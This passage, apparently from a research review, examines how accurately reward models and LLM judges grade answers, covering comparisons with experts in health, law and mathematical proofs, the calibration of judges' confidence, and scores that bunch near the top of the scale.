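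Accuracy matters most when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, since the pick depends only on the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues found that across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. But when the researchers used 17 reward models for training, those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good models, provided that the reward model and the trained model came from the same family and used similar training questions. Some reward models with high scores but a different base model gave much worse results. One explanation, from Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model may separate one model's answers well and another's poorly.

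Reward models with higher measured accuracy can even produce worse models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. Its reward models compared two stories, either giving a verdict at once or reasoning first. The ones that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the ones that answered at once trained models that wrote better.

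The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The final judge of the stories was a model that answers without reasoning first, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar models. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Among the reward models that answered immediately, larger ones generally trained better writers, even when the reward model was already larger than the writer. A more capable reward model can therefore be worth the cost, but developers have to train with it to find out, because its accuracy on a fixed test may not predict the result.

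## Accuracy and confidence of judges in expert fields

If missing knowledge limits judges, they should make more mistakes in law, medicine and research mathematics than on everyday questions. These mistakes would matter less if the judges' confidence fell along with their accuracy, because people could then check the verdicts with low confidence. *No Free Labels* could sort its finance questions by whether the judge had solved them. Legal and medical questions often have several acceptable answers, so studies in these fields usually compare judges' verdicts with those of specialists instead.

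### Health advice

In an early comparison, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to 25 requests for advice in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs. The table shows how often the two sides preferred the same answer, where chance would give 50%.

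| Comparison | Dietetics (%) | Mental health (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68 | 64 |
| Experts with one another | 75 | 72 |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and lay people | 76 | 76 |

GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts, perhaps because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. It often overlooked problems that the experts described in their written reasons. One dietitian rejected an answer that didn't explain the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also often praised detail, while the experts sometimes preferred a shorter answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

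The samples are too small to compare the two fields. GPT-4's agreement figures are all multiples of 4%, which is one question in 25, so telling it to act as an expert probably changed the result on only one question in each field. When asked only which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80% of the time, but each figure appears to be based on about ten questions. The study also didn't test what GPT-4 knew about either field.

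Few studies compare newer judges with medical specialists. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in medical grading, but the physicians' review in their study is still incomplete. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two small judges agreed with the commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. But no dental hygienist has graded the coach's answers, and judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. One commercial judge reported invented facts that the other judges did not report, and agreement alone can't show whether it was right.

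### A legal exam in Poland

The gap between the LLM judge and the experts was much wider in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models took a multiple-choice knowledge test with access to a legal database, then wrote a judgment on a case. The official examiners graded the judgments, and GPT-4o graded them separately using the official criteria.

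| Model | Knowledge test (%) | Judgment, examiners (of 100) | Judgment, GPT-4o (of 100) | Use of legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 11B | 70 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 knowledge questions, of which it got 20 right. The pass mark for the written part was 50, so all three models failed by the examiners' scores but passed easily by GPT-4o's. The gap between the best and worst judgments was only 5 points in GPT-4o's scores, compared with 29 in the examiners'.

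GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 out of 10 for style and language, close to the 7 the examiners gave GPT-4.1 and Claude. The large differences between their scores were in legal substance. The judgments cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, but they looked professional enough that even the examiners found them convincing at first.

The knowledge test is weak evidence about the judge, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o didn't take it. GPT-4o could extract facts such as dates and fees from earlier cases with about 97% accuracy, so it could probably follow the documents. The paper describes the judge's input in two ways, only one of which includes the correct legal analysis, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o lacked the relevant law or had it and failed to apply it. The study shows that model grading can fail badly, but three judgments by one older model are too few to estimate how often.

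### When experts disagree

Disagreement among experts lowers the score that even a perfect judge can get. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each expert picks it 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

This is close to the 75% agreement among the dietitians. A perfect judge would agree with any one of them only 85% of the time. A majority of three experts would be right 94% of the time, and the next table also shows agreement with that majority.

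| Judge | Agreement with one expert (%) | Agreement with a majority of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 85 | 94 |
| Another expert, right 85% of the time | 75 | 81 |
| Right 70% of the time | 64 | 68 |

Scoring judges against a single expert shrinks the measured differences between them. The perfect judge is 30 points more accurate than the one that is right 70% of the time, but its measured lead is only 21 points. In the table, a perfect judge also agrees with an expert more often than the experts agree with one another, so the experts' agreement rate isn't an upper limit for a judge. These calculations assume independent errors. If experts share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake can score higher than a perfect one.

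The calculations also assume that one answer is better, but experts can disagree because the rules allow two readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in essays for a mock Thai bar exam. Forty-two people and eight models answered three questions on business law, and the examiners didn't know that models were taking part. Three examiners each graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. Twenty-six models graded them too, using the same grading rules and official answers.

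The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

Nearly all of this difference came from three answers. They had the right conclusion but left out the section of the law that decided the case, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. Without these answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

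None of the 26 models consistently followed the stricter examiner, and 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with the examiners on average will therefore get one that follows the majority reading, although the rules also allow the minority reading.

The Thai study also allows a rare comparison between what models know and how they grade, because the eight models that took the exam were among the judges. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that exam scores don't predict judging, since the model with the lowest exam score sided most clearly with the majority of examiners. But siding with the majority doesn't show how well a model graded. The next table uses the published correlations between the scores each model gave and those the three examiners gave.

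| Model | Exam score (of 30) | Average correlation with the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | 0.48 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.49 |

The three models that scored highest on the exam also agreed most with the examiners. Across the eight models, exam score and average agreement correlate at about 0.68, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.94. Three of the 15 answers were also Claude's own. This evidence is weak, but it suggests a link between knowing the law and grading well, even among judges that had the official answers.

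### Grading mathematical proofs

Graders have less room to reasonably disagree about proofs than about legal essays, though they still differ over partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the official solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 altered solutions from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%.

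Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so marks four points apart count 16 times as much as marks one point apart. Even with the official solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, no model reached 0.70. Without the solution and scheme, a judge also has to work out a correct proof, and the best score was 0.53.

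Ospanov and colleagues then changed the grading procedure. The judge wrote a case for each of the eight possible marks and repeatedly rated how fair these cases were, rating the most promising ones more often. The table shows results for four judges that had the official solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | Kappa, majority vote | Average points above the experts' mark | Kappa, arguing for each mark |
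|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.6 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 0.35 |

The new procedure nearly doubled Qwen's kappa without giving the judges any additional mathematics. A mixture of prompts had similarly helped the small models in Naik and colleagues' study. The planted errors may be unusually hard to notice because the rest of each solution closely follows a correct one.

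Research problems test whether models' grading has improved as fast as their solving. The Ramanujan Challenge, run in July and August 2026, set eight number theory problems whose solutions the organisers had proved but not published. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) reports that leading models couldn't solve any of them from a single prompt when the challenge opened. Participants still sent in correct proofs of all eight, most or all of them made with AI help. The organisers also set two open conjectures, and one participant proved one of them.

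Three models then graded 137 submitted proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. On average, they matched the mathematicians' verdicts 66.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 39.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best at 73.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 at 65.7% and GPT-6 Luna at 59.1%.

By our calculation from these results, the three models accepted about 72% of the correct proofs and 12% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. Naik and colleagues reported 0.77 to 0.88 for olympiad proofs. The tasks differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that grading is much less accurate on research problems.

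Sorani and colleagues tried to improve the grading by having each model summarise the proof and any supporting code separately, then compare the summaries before giving a verdict. The models then accepted fewer flawed proofs (8%) but also fewer correct ones (64%). The procedure worked better for the code, where agreement with the mathematicians rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

A single reviewer graded each part of a submission, so these figures don't show how often two mathematicians would have agreed. The reviewers also used AI summaries and an AI assistant, and any mistakes these tools shared with the model graders would have raised the measured agreement. The study doesn't analyse the verdicts it collected from the stronger Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show that the strongest models are worse at grading proofs than at solving problems. It does show that some cheaper models are still unreliable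 graders of research proofs.

Participants could also submit proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This removes most of the need for a judge, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Of the four Lean submissions for the conjecture that a participant proved, one was complete and correct, and two didn't formalise the theorem at all.

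*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false statement in an ordinary written proof can undermine everything after it without any visible sign. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had a judge check research proofs one step at a time and limited which theorems a proof could rely on. The judge still rejected some valid proofs, mostly because they left out things that specialists take for granted. Kong and colleagues found the same strictness in GPT-5.5. Knowing what a field allows a writer to omit is also expert knowledge, and a judge could lack it while knowing all the relevant theorems.

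Cheaper judges seem to need more help. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) abandoned a plan to check proofs with small or inexpensive models because the ones it tried, including gpt-oss-120b, were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gpt-oss-120b judged about as well as much more expensive models, probably in part because the judges there had a correct proof and a marking scheme.

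### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge is from this. Researchers group the verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

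Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total.

Suppose a judge is 90% confident in every verdict but is right 88% of the time in contract law and 62% of the time in tax law. Its ECE is 0.02 in contract law and 0.28 in tax law. The next table shows what happens when a developer tries to correct the confidence afterwards, if half the verdicts come from each field.

| Confidence after correction | ECE, contract law | ECE, tax law | ECE, both together |
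|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in both fields (no correction) | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 88% in both, fitted on contract law | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 75% in both, fitted on both together | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 88% and 62%, fitted on each field | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A confidence correction fitted on contract law leaves the judge badly overconfident in tax law. One fitted on both fields together makes the judge look perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident in one field and overconfident in the other. Only a separate correction for each field solves the problem, and that requires expert labels in each.

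*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tests whether a correction fitted on one task works on another when the judge and the answers stay the same. According to the paper, earlier studies found that judges are overconfident but did not test such transfer. Developers therefore have little basis for assuming that a judge's confidence means the same thing in medicine as in general chat.

### Repeated runs and bunched scores

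Many judges give a score without stating their confidence. Grading the same answer several times might reveal how sure a judge is, since its scores should vary more when it is unsure. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this consistency in 12 open models in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Each judge scored the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, grading each answer ten times without a reference. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%.

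The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Several judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which led to many ties. The table shows how some of the judges scored pairs of answers. "Preferred" means preferred by GPT-4, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

| Judge | Preferred answer scored higher (%) | Tie (%) | Rejected answer scored higher (%) |
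|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Selene 70B (trained as a judge) | 56.4 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 42.7 | 39.7 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.6 | 22.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, about 70B | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |

Qwen 2.5 was among the most consistent judges, but it gave the preferred answer the higher score less often than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, because it gave so many ties. Giving most answers similar scores can itself make a judge look consistent. A judge that gives every answer an 8 has no variation between runs, so consistency is a poor proxy for confidence. Always using the model's most likely score removes the variation between runs, but it also hides the model's uncertainty.

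Girrbach and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 8, 30% of 9 and 10% of 7, and another a 60% chance of 8, 10% of 9 and 30% of 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8. A similar method asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The two methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five points without adding any knowledge. The "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and matched human and GPT-4 ratings less well, so a judge's probabilities can be extreme even for answers of middling quality.

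These tests used general prompts, so they don't show whether bunching is worse in expert fields, but it does occur there. GPT-4o gave the three Polish judgments 85 to 90 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 Thai answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although it could have used half-point steps.

### Whether more capable judges are better calibrated

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests this on JudgeBench with 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. But a lower calibration error (ECE) in larger models would not be enough to show that they are less confident when they are wrong. If the judge in the tax example became right 80% of the time and stayed 90% confident in every verdict, its ECE would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, but its confidence would still not indicate which verdicts to check.

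A better test is whether a judge is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and whether this difference grows as models improve. The studies of expert fields described here don't report this. Chen and colleagues found that larger models often held more firmly to their own wrong answers, which is a reason for doubt, although that study measured choices rather than confidence. More capable judges are often more accurate, but there is not yet good evidence that their confidence better indicates when they are wrong.
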